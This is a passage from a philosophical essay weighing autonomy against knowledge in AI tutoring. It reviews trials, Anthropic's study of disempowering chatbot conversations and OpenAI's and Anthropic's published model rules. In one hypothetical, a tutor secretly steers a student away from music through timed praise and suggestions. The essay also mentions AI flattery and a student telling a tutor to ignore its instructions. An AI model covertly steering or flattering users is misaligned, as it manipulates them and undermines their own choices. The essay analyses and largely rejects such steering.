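| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
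| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The groups are tiny, and people who ask for explanations may be better learners anyway. Still, the two people with the highest average also let the chatbot write their code, though they did the work of understanding it themselves. This fits the earlier conclusion that a person can give up some control and still gain knowledge, as long as she does the activity in which the knowledge consists.

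The recordings come closer than exam grades to measuring how much people handed decisions over, because they show what each person asked for and when. But they do not show whether handing a decision over was a mistake. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as possible and paid a flat fee of 150 dollars, so a programmer who had no further use for Trio had good reason to paste in the code. Her low score measures how much she learned, but not how well she directed herself.

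### A help button for chess players

A chess experiment by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani isolates the effect of letting learners get help on demand. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, describes the participants as 216 members of chess clubs with at least a year of training, about half of them 18 or younger. They trained at home for 12 weeks on an app that gave everyone the same automatic alerts (Poulidis, *Research platform overview*). One randomly chosen group could also press a button at any time to get more help, including the best next move.

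According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, players who could press a button for AI help improved by 30 per cent, while players without the button improved by 64 per cent. Those with the button also completed 24 per cent fewer training games. They pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game by the twelfth. The gap in improvement remained weeks after the training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of Hamsa Bastani's business school.

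The harm came from asking for help with positions that were difficult but within the player's ability. Help with trivial or nearly impossible positions made little difference. More motivated players were harmed less, but stronger players were no better than beginners at resisting the help button. The players were aware of the tradeoff, and one told the researchers that using the button would not win games against humans later.

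Here two of the four kinds of loss trade off against each other. Players without the button had fewer options, and the app decided when to give them tips. Players with the button handed over more of their moves, which the researchers measured by counting requests. They did not need to measure the loss of options, because the trial's design imposed it.

The result supports Wall's claim that an enticing option can draw people away from plans they care about. It also raises a problem for Hurka's argument that refusing options realizes agency. On his account, the button should add a little value each time a player refuses to use it, even if other losses outweigh that value. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, analyse a mathematical model in which resisting temptation is a burden, so having AI available can leave a researcher worse off even if she never uses it. In the model,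 AI can also increase how much people learn in some cases, so the model does not imply that removing the option is always better.

The chess trial gives only limited support for imposed trades. The players had joined a training programme because they wanted to improve, and removing the button helped them do so. This is the kind of evidence Conly uses, about people who choose poor means to their own ends. The trial gives no reason to make someone learn chess if she doesn't care about it. It also did not let players choose to have the button removed, which would have been an own trade.

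### Trials in which AI tutoring helped

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, expected that restricting access to an AI tutor would help students, and found the opposite. In a Berlin laboratory, 334 university students had 25 minutes to study an extract from an economics textbook. One group had only the text. Another could also question an AI tutor throughout. A third had to read alone for ten minutes before the tutor became available. Everyone then took the same 25-question test without the text or the tutor, and earned 0.25 euros for each correct answer.

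Students with unrestricted access scored 0.34 standard deviations above the control group, or about 8.6 per cent higher. Students with restricted access, who had to read first, scored only 0.13 standard deviations above it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The abstract says that unrestricted access significantly outperformed restricted access, but that comparison missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.066). In the logs, students with unrestricted access turned to the tutor gradually, while those who had to wait sent it a burst of long requests. The gains were largest for students who began with less knowledge and for those who reported less procrastination.

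This trial restricted students' self-direction only by giving them fewer options for ten minutes. The researchers recorded when students used the tutor and what they asked it. These records show how students used their freedom, but don't measure how much they had.

The results may differ from those of the chess trial because the help replaced different things. The chess button supplied the move that the player was supposed to learn to find. The Berlin tutor explained a text and could not answer test questions that students had not yet seen. Duration may also matter, since the Berlin students had only 25 minutes to form bad habits and the chess players had 12 weeks. Both explanations are guesses, because neither experiment varied these features separately.

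Three other trials report good results, but they compare AI tutoring with ordinary teaching:

- A crossover trial in undergraduate physics, by Kestin and colleagues, gave each student both kinds of teaching in turn. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) reports that a carefully designed AI tutor produced higher immediate gains than classes built around active learning.
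- In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), 165 pupils in the United Kingdom had maths help either from human tutors alone or from a Google model called LearnLM, whose messages a human tutor checked before sending. Pupils in the LearnLM group solved 66.2 per cent of new problems, compared with 60.7 per cent in the other.
- *StudentBench* (2026) compared 13 AI tutors, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. One AI tutor produced gains statistically equivalent to an expert human's, at about 918 times lower cost for each percentage point gained.

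These trials provide little evidence about trading autonomy for knowledge. A pupil following a good human tutor may give up as much control as one following a program, and the reported gains do not show which pupil directed more of the work. The gains do suggest that AI help need not reduce learning, so the losses in the Turkish and chess trials must come from something more specific than the use of AI.

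### Whether learners choose the restricted tutor

In the Turkish trial and the chess trial, the researchers imposed the restriction. An adult might instead choose a tutor that withholds answers. Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, gave 885 students in an introductory programming course a chatbot that explained ideas without writing code. Students could remove this limit whenever they wished by clicking a "See Solution" button.

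Half of the students never pressed the button for any of the three problems. Eighteen per cent used it for one problem, 18 per cent for two and 14 per cent for all three. Students who never used it averaged 73 on the course's supervised exams, about the same as those who used it once (72) or twice (73). Those who used it for all three problems averaged 66, perhaps because struggling students needed it more. The study is observational, so it cannot show that choosing the restricted tutor helped anyone.

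The researchers used only button presses to measure whether students handed over decisions, but students also explained their choices. Many who avoided the button wanted to solve the problems themselves. Some who pressed it were checking finished work or were short of time. One wanted someone else to remove the option for her, writing "don't give us the option to be lazy". The chatbot did not receive the text of each problem, so poor explanations may also have led some students to press the button.

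Other evidence on what learners choose is mixed. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of college STEM students in which 54 per cent used AI to support their own reasoning and 46 per cent used it as a shortcut to answers. In one of Liu's experiments, according to theslowai, 61 per cent of participants with access to AI used it to get direct answers, 27 per cent used it for hints or clarification, and 12 per cent did not use it. The three groups had done equally well on a test beforehand.

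Learners may also ask for help at the wrong moments. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 players on an online chess platform. The players were far more likely to seek AI feedback after successes than after failures, even though feedback on successes lowered their later performance and feedback on failures raised it.

Outside a laboratory, restrictions on AI help mostly limit people who are willing to accept them. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), a physics instructor describes building a chatbot that asked questions instead of giving answers, for a class of about fifteen. It was excellent for students who wanted to engage but useless for those who wanted the answer, because an unrestricted chatbot was "two browser tabs away".

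A better experiment would let some learners choose between a restricted and an open tutor, assign one or the other to the rest at random, and test everyone later without AI. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) proposes part of this. The proposed trial would compare no tutor, a tutor that withholds answers and a version that can explain them, with a test two weeks later, and would measure how much frustration students tolerate before leaving. It would also be useful to record learners' goals first, as in *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026), where 106 German pupils chose theirs before using a tutor, from a list that included final solutions and hints without answers. Researchers who know that a pupil wanted only hints can check whether she ended up copying solutions. Copying them would be a failure of self-direction by her own standard, whether or not hints are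 better.

### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

Most people who use chatbots are not taking a course. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values.

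A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for disempowerment. A conversation has reality distortion potential when the chatbot could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. It has value judgment distortion potential when the user delegates moral judgments to the chatbot, and action distortion potential when the user delegates decisions or actions that depend on their values. In one common pattern, people asked for complete romantic messages and what hour to send them, and seemed to use the messages word for word.

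Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a person regretting a message she had sent. They found distorted actions in 0.018 per cent of conversations (roughly 270) and distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent (roughly 720), and detected no distorted value judgments. These rates are probably underestimates, because people who regret following the advice may never go back and say so. Another version of Claude made the ratings, and more than 95 per cent of them fell within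 one level of a human's rating, which is a loose test on a four-level scale.

Reality distortion resembles steering, although people often invited it by seeking confirmation of what they already believed. The other two forms are ways of handing over decisions. The study does not cover the loss of options, and it covers lost capacity only in part. The researchers rated whether people seemed unable to function without the chatbot, but they treated this as a risk factor for disempowerment. By their definition, losing a skill is disempowering only if a person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by her values, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS is not disempowered.

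Deference does not in itself count as disempowerment either. A man who asks Claude what to do every morning, gets advice that fits his values and never regrets it would not be disempowered on this definition, though he hardly lives autonomously. In Enoch's terms, the study is closer to measuring non-alienation than sovereignty. The definition is also not perfectionist, since the researchers hold that each person must discover her own values, so someone content to count pebbles could be fully empowered if his beliefs were accurate.

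In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up ratings than average. The researchers suggest that this may show a weakness in training AI systems on people's immediate approval, or a lasting human desire to defer. Given these ratings, immediate approval is also poor evidence that someone has made a good trade. The share of such conversations appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed. None of these figures measures what anyone gained in knowledge or achievement.

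### Why test scores cannot set an exchange rate

An exchange rate between autonomy and knowledge would require a measure of each. The trials measure knowledge or skill with tests, and they record self-direction, if at all, as counts of requests, button presses or kinds of question. Such counts don't measure autonomy, because a person who asks which knight to move in a chess game gives up much less self-direction than one who asks whom to marry. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* comes closer by examining how well disadvantaged students regulate their own learning, and reports that an AI mentor forbidden to supply answers can support this. But regulating one's own learning is not the same as autonomy, since a student could plan her revision expertly in a subject that her school would not let her drop.

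A further difficulty in the chess trial is that whether autonomy rose or fell depends on what autonomy means. If it means having options, the players without the button had less autonomy and gained more skill, so they seem to have traded one for the other. If it means making one's own moves, they had more of both and made no trade.

Even if researchers overcame these problems and established that a certain course reduces autonomy by 15 units and increases knowledge by 28, they would not know whether the exchange is worth making. Under the square-root formula, the same exchange made the university student better off and the novice worse off, although a trial that enrolled both would record identical changes for each.

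Researchers could ask learners how many marks they would give up to keep the help button. This would measure the rate at which those learners are willing to trade, which is what a desire theorist wants to know. A perfectionist thinks people can be wrong about the value of both goods, so she cannot assume that the rate they accept is the correct one. If the goods are incommensurable, there is no fixed rate to find.

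The scores also leave out much of what makes knowledge and achievement valuable. A multiple-choice test taken a few minutes after reading does not show whether a student can use one law to explain several facts, or whether she still cares about economics a year later. The trials last from a few minutes to a few months, so they could miss the loss of autonomy as a way of living, which can take decades.

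Trials are more decisive when they show that people who give up some autonomy gain nothing in return. The Turkish pupils who copied solutions from GPT Base did less of their own thinking, and their group did worse on the exam than pupils with a textbook. Anyone who values self-direction or knowledge can conclude that copying was a poor way to learn mathematics, however she weighs the two.

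## What an AI meant to cultivate excellence may do

A company that builds an AI tutor has to decide what the tutor does when a student asks for the answer, and test scores alone cannot settle that. Suppose the student is now twenty. She still composes, she is taking a university course in mathematics, and she uses one of these four tutors:

- Push on request: she asks the tutor to push her, and it won't show her a solution until she has made a serious attempt. She can end the arrangement at any time with one command.
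- Hints by default: the tutor gives hints instead of answers, but she can press a button to see the full solution.
- Locked hints: the tutor has no such button, and her university requires everyone on the course to use it.
- Hidden steering: the developer has built the tutor to treat mathematics as the better pursuit for someone with her gift. Without telling her, it praises her proofs more warmly than her music, brings up doctoral programmes when she seems cheerful, and suggests long problem sets in the weeks when she usually composes.

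In the works discussed so far, Hurka, Sher, Raz, Wall, Feinberg and Darwall write about people, schools and governments rather than AI, so the verdicts on the four tutors are inferences from their arguments.

### Weighing the student's gains and losses

On Hurka's theory, the best tutor leaves the student with the most valuable combination of goods, and her agreement matters only through its effects. In the earlier invented example, she has 64 units of autonomy and 36 of knowledge, whose square roots add up to 14. Suppose working through the course properly would increase her knowledge by 13 units, and losing the solution button would reduce her autonomy by 4.

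| Tutor | She does the work | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Hints by default | 8 + 7 = 15 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
| Locked hints | 7.75 + 7 = 14.75 | 7.75 + 6 = 13.75 |

The lock takes away about a quarter of a point whether or not she does the work, and doing the work adds a full point. Locked hints are therefore better for her only if they raise her chance of doing the work by more than about 25 percentage points. In the programming course where students could remove the limit on their chatbot, half of them never did. A lock would have made those students worse off. A student who copies whenever she can might gain a great deal from a lock, and a developer who picks one setting for everybody has to average over both kinds of student.

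If the asymmetry argument is right, withholding answers can stop a student from copying but cannot make her think. This fits the exam results of the Turkish pupils whose tutor gave only hints.

An AI that pushes a student when she asks it to does well on Hurka's theory, because a student who asks will probably do the work, and she keeps nearly all her autonomy. But if a tutor with settings she couldn't change would teach her much more, that tutor would do better on the theory.

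Hidden steering exposes the gap in Hurka's account of agency, because counting the student's options would show no loss. Suppose Hurka finds a way to measure the loss, and it comes to 28 units of autonomy. The student's autonomy score falls from 8 to 6. She needs to gain 28 units of knowledge to offset this, which raises her knowledge score from 6 to 8. She needs to gain still more to make up for the music she would have written, and for what she stops learning if she discovers the steering and no longer trusts the tutor. The theory does not forbid hidden steering, but it requires a large gain to justify it.

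### Whether she is acting on her reasons

Sher would ask whether the student's reasons determine what she does. Pushing her at her own request does well by this test, because she knows that she copies when she is tired, and the arrangement lets that knowledge determine what she does late in the evening.

Giving hints by default also leaves her free to act on her reasons, as long as she can easily see the button. Some students in the programming course pressed theirs to check finished work, which is a good reason to want a solution. A lock would stop them as well as students who were being lazy. If she has a concert in two days and has already spent an hour on a problem, she may have a very good reason to read the solution and move on. Sher could still allow the lock, because he thinks other goods can outweigh some loss of autonomy. But he does not require anyone to maximize the good, so the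 university could just as well keep the button.

Sher's defences of influence do little to justify an AI tutor that secretly steers a student from music towards mathematics. The student would not have met the same influence anyway, because a friend or a film would not have timed its remarks to her moods. She may later come to value mathematics for good reasons, but a tutor that makes composing look dull also weakens her grasp of the reasons for choosing music. To claim that the gain outweighs the loss, the developer would have to show that mathematics is clearly better for her than music. Sher's position therefore counts against this tutor in nearly every case, although it might allow some mild steering of a student who had never thought about either subject.

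### Autonomy at the centre of her life

Pushing a student when she asks for it and giving hints by default both meet Raz's conditions for autonomy. Pushing on request also binds the student, but Wall does not object to a student binding herself.

Locked hints remove an option, and how much that matters depends on what she would have done with it. Copying a solution to hand it in is close to worthless, so Raz would see little harm in losing that option. But reading a worked proof is an ordinary way to learn mathematics, though the loss is small if her textbook has worked proofs. Wall could also accept a narrow restriction for a term if it gave her better choices afterwards. He would have much more reason to object if the tutor set so much work that she had to stop composing, because she has built her life around it.

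Hidden steering fails Raz's condition of independence from manipulation, since it subjects the student's choices to the developer's will. If neither mathematics nor music is better for her, the developer is also not steering her towards a better goal, and telling her about the steering would not change that. If the tutor secretly drew Raz's pebble counter into mathematics, only the first objection would apply, because he would be steered towards something better.

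Wall's worry about enticing options also applies to the tutor, because an absorbing series of problems can draw a composer away from her own plans. A tutor that followed Wall would sometimes have to remind her of those plans, such as the concert.

### Her claim to decide

If autonomy is a claim that others must respect, the AI's developer needs to know which decisions belong to the user and whether she has made them. How much she would learn is irrelevant. When the AI pushes her because she asked it to, it acts on her authority, and she keeps that authority because she can tell it to stop. An AI that gives hints by default also leaves her the final say, provided she knows about the button that overrides them.

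Locked hints are less of a problem for this position than they may seem. The student's claim to direct her own life does not mean that a teacher or company must give her answers. A violin teacher may refuse to play a passage for a pupil who wants to copy it. When an adult freely enrols on a course that uses a locked tutor, she accepts its terms. Her complaint would be stronger if the university made her take the course or announced the lock only after she had paid.

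Hidden steering wrongs her even if she becomes a distinguished mathematician and is grateful. Someone who thinks very large gains can override her claim against being steered would have to allow a rare exception, but distinction in mathematics is a weak case for one compared with saving a life.

The table sets out the inferred verdicts for the twenty-year-old student.

| Tutor | Hurka: weighing | Sher: reasons | Raz and Wall: centre of a good life | Autonomy as a claim |
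|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push on request | Usually the best of the four | Allow | Allow | Allow while she can end it |
| Hints by default | Allow; best for students who rarely need a lock | Allow if the button is easy to see | Allow | Allow if she knows about the button |
| Locked hints | Allow only if students become much more likely to do the work | Allow for a clear gain | Allow if narrow and temporary | Allow if she freely chose the course |
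| Hidden steering | Allow only for a very large gain | Reject in nearly every case | Reject | Reject |

Her claim to decide is weaker at sixteen. A lock is then much easier to defend on every view, but hidden steering is not. Feinberg thinks adults should keep a child's central options open, and this tutor would be closing one of them without her knowledge.

### From governments to products

Much of the literature behind these verdicts is about what a state may do, but a company cannot fine or imprison a student for copying an answer. The worst it can do is refuse to serve her. Raz's argument that criminal penalties cut people off from nearly every worthwhile pursuit therefore does not apply to a locked tutor. Colburn's argument about coercion applies only when someone else makes the threat, such as a university that fails students who don't use the tutor.

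Companies, however, have more scope than governments to steer people. A government has to tell people what a law is if it wants them to obey it, but an AI tutor can influence a student through thousands of small choices of wording and timing that she never notices. Objections to manipulation therefore matter more for products than for laws, and objections to coercion matter less.

Citizens don't individually consent to each law, but a student signs up for a tutor, so a trade that a company designed looks like one she made herself. Her consent covers only what she understood. Accepting general terms of service does not mean she agrees to be steered out of music. If she knowingly asked a tutor to make her a better mathematician by any honest means, without explaining its methods, her consent would cover a good deal of influence she doesn't notice, but not a change of goal.

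The person who agrees to the terms may also not be the one who uses the tutor. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, distinguishes users from developers, who build products on those models. Users may not know about the developer's instructions, and their goals may differ from the developer's. A school that buys a tutor consents only for itself, so the trade may be imposed on a pupil as much as any school rule is.

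People can also leave a product more easily than a country. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude partly because it trusts that those with overly restrictive rules will lose customers. This makes a lock less objectionable but also less useful, because a student who wants the answer can open another chatbot. Competition may even favor the tutors that give answers most readily. Being able to leave doesn't protect people from hidden steering, since they won't leave because of an influence they haven't noticed. A student may also find it hard to leave a tutor that stores three years of her work, or that her university uses to grade her.

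A tutor may also know far more about a particular student than any official does. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, expect AI systems with long memories to track a person's goals, values and growth over long periods. Such a tutor might predict better than the student which problems she will abandon. Hurka's case against imposing excellence on adults relies partly on officials' ignorance, so on his theory the tutor's better knowledge strengthens the case for a lock. But the tutor knows only what the student does in front of it, which may be all of her mathematics and none of her music. Its knowledge also does not help it choose between goods that nobody can rank, or give it authority to overrule an adult.

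The last difference is scale. A mentor who leans towards mathematics affects a few pupils, but Laukkonen and colleagues cite an estimate that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems every month. Suppose a million students are torn between music and mathematics, and half would choose each. If an AI tutor's slight lean towards mathematics changes the minds of one in twenty who would have chosen music, 25,000 fewer people study it. Neither subject is better, so none of the 25,000 can show that she is worse off. But if Raz is right that careers depend on social practices, a country with fewer music students will have fewer teachers, ensembles and listeners, which will worsen the prospects of those who still choose music, even though the tutor didn't change their minds.

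One way to limit this is to apply to tutors Wall's principle that a state should be neutral between ideals that reason cannot rank. When a student asks which subject to choose, a tutor that followed it could give her the best case for each and help her compare them. Another solution would be to have many tutors that lean different ways and say so, as human mentors do. Laukkonen and colleagues prefer something like this, with many centres of oversight and room for communities to adapt their own systems. They also report that the most advanced language models are far more alike than human populations are, so many tutors built on the same few models might all lean the same way.

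### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

In its published rules, OpenAI ranks instructions in five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override the root rules in a conversation. Users can override guidelines even implicitly, and OpenAI puts as many rules as it can at that level "to maximally empower end users and avoid being paternalistic". It aims to maximize users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible.

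Push on request and hints by default fit these rules easily because the user can give or withdraw the instructions herself. Locked hints fit them too. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has told the assistant to act as a maths tutor for a fourteen- or fifteen-year-old and to give hints without the solution. The student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI wants the assistant to keep guiding her because a developer's instruction outranks a user's. This reason does not depend on what the student would gain.

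A root rule headed "No other objectives" forbids the assistant to adopt goals of its own, so a tutor may not decide to steer composers into mathematics. A developer's hidden goal is harder to exclude. OpenAI tells the assistant not to apply instructions quietly in a way that misleads the user, but makes an exception for instructions explicitly marked confidential. A university could try to use that exception to hide its steering, but OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, which should rule this out. OpenAI argues elsewhere that publishing such rules is a matter of fairness, because people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does. A student could not understand this if the tutor secretly favoured mathematics.

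One of OpenAI's default assumptions sounds perfectionist. Unless it has evidence to the contrary, the assistant should assume that users have a weak preference for self-actualization, kindness, the pursuit of truth and the flourishing of humanity. But this is a guess about what people want, and their instructions override it. If the student says she only wants the answer, OpenAI does not ask the assistant to believe that understanding the proof would still be better for her. The assistant may think about how to help users reach their long-term goals, and may politely object when a request runs against their best interests, but it must respect their final decision. It may therefore use argument, the method Sher thinks safest, but not most of his other methods.

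OpenAI is stricter about reliance. Its *Model Release Notes* describe a section added in October 2025, "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. This is a root rule, so users cannot waive it. Under the same section, the assistant should also help people build tools for navigating the world instead of making decisions for them. For example, when a user asks whether to leave her boyfriend, OpenAI wants a reply that leaves the decision with her.

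A user who wants to hand her romantic decisions to the assistant therefore cannot fully do so. Feinberg objected to stopping adults from making such trades, but his objection is weaker here because a mentor may decline to run someone's life without preventing her from asking somebody else. The objection would be stronger if every assistant declined.

OpenAI has since revised the document twice, in December 2025 and August 2026, and highlighted rules for teenagers in its notes on both revisions. It also warns that its models do not yet fully follow the published rules.

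Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its model Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and also to give weight to their long-term flourishing. *Claude's Constitution* treats reliance as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve.

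OpenAI and Anthropic would probably treat the student alike if she had asked to be pushed, but they would differ more if she had given no instructions. OpenAI has the assistant start from a weak guess about her preferences, while Anthropic asks Claude to care about how her life goes. Neither approach is fully perfectionist, because a test of what she would endorse on reflection still depends on her attitudes. If she thought it over carefully and was content never to understand the proof, Anthropic's test would count her reliance on Claude as acceptable, but Hurka would still say she was missing something.

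### A tutor for teenagers

In August 2026 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for people aged 13 to 17 that combines several of the four designs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut with an assignment, a reminder can redirect her to Study Mode, which uses guiding questions and step-by-step help. Teenagers or parents can also set Study Hours, when Study Mode is on by default.

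Study Hours are close to push on request when the teenager sets them, and closer to hints by default when a parent does. According to *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026), parental controls work only if both the teenager and the parent opt in. However, OpenAI automatically places users in the teenage version, with no choice, if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

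OpenAI justifies this treatment on the grounds that teens have different developmental needs than adults (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). A defender of autonomy as a claim can accept that reason, which would not support treating a thirty-year-old woman the same way. But Ortutay reports that OpenAI does not verify ages. It estimates them from signs such as the kinds of questions a person asks, so a thirty-year-old who asks for help with school algebra may find herself under rules meant for children. On Hurka's theory, this matters little if the hints teach her more. On the view that she has a claim to decide, the mistake mildly infringes that claim, and correcting it quickly matters more than how much algebra she learns.

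OpenAI says its early evaluation of tools like Study Mode showed promising gains in student performance, but its announcement includes no figures. The company also says that active retrieval and self-explanation help people remember more than passive review does. If so, a teenager who works through the steps gains some knowledge and gives up very little autonomy, since she can still look for the answer elsewhere.

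### Proposals for AI that helps people flourish

Laukkonen and colleagues, whose affiliations include the University of Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, think that developers should aim for more than this. Most work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, has concentrated on preventing harm, and they compare it to a psychology that studied only illness. A system could pass every safety test and still flatter people, or give them quick answers when they wanted to understand. They propose "positive alignment", in which systems stay safe and also actively support human and ecological flourishing, in ways that users help to define.

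They describe four families of theories of the good life: hedonic theories, desire theories, objective lists and perfectionism. They decline to choose among these, and suggest that the elements support one another. Virtues help people achieve worthwhile goals, for example, and achievement brings satisfaction. That may often be true, but the hard cases are those in which the theories disagree. If the student had dropped mathematics at sixteen, that would have been a loss for her only according to objective lists and perfectionism. A developer who wants to help her flourish has to know whether to press her to continue.

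The proposal deals with such cases by leaving the decision to the user. Laukkonen and colleagues accept "consented guidance", in which people authorize a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals. They reject "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces the goals. A system may therefore push users who ask for it, but it may not steer them covertly. They call this arrangement "scaffolded autonomy" and compare it to hiring a lawyer or doctor for their superior judgment while keeping the final choice.

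Some of their technical suggestions would allow more than that. They want future models to resist short-term preferences that conflict with a user's stated long-term goals. If the student has stated the goal and can withdraw it, the model is still pushing her at her request. They also want memory systems to put a person's reflective values ahead of her impulsive requests, so the system has to work out which wishes are reflective. A tutor that classed the student's wish to compose as an impulse would come close to steering her covertly, even though it was trying to serve her deeper goals. Telling her how it had classified her wishes and letting her correct it would remove most of the problem.

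Other researchers they discuss accept different trades. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) criticize aligning AI systems with individual preferences. From this and related work, Laukkonen and colleagues take the idea that the standards of a role may sometimes override what a user prefers. Good tutors do not usually write their pupils' proofs, so this idea could justify locked hints without any claim about how much the student's autonomy is worth. An older proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), goes much further. It would have a superintelligent AI act on what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, so it could override what they want now. Laukkonen and colleagues doubt that human flourishing converges on one coherent endpoint, and the argument from goods that nobody can rank gives their doubt some support.

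They also criticize their own project. A system could push people towards a narrow set of values, hide the assumptions behind it, and defend its nudges as kindness. It could treat well-being as a single quantity to maximize, when people ought to decide for themselves how to live. They admit that success is easier to judge when the goal is to prevent harm, because people can agree on what a model should not do without agreeing on what a good life is.

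Success is also hard to measure. They would like long studies that show whether an AI system helps someone grow or makes her dependent, and they suggest counting a tutor successful when it helps someone finish a task and also teaches her to do it alone. Hurka or Bradford could accept that as a rough measure of achievement. Because long studies are slow, the proposal also includes short-term signs, such as changes in a person's sense of autonomy. But a student who doesn't know she is being steered may feel entirely in control, so a developer who relied on that sign could reward the design that the proposal rejects. The signs an outside observer could look for, such as whether she ever disagrees with the tutor, would be better evidence.

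Laukkonen and colleagues would also let people choose a system that just follows instructions. The student could pick it, ask for every solution and never understand a proof. They accept that loss of knowledge because they want each person to decide what an AI system pursues for her. On Hurka's theory, developers should compare that loss with what she would lose under a lock.
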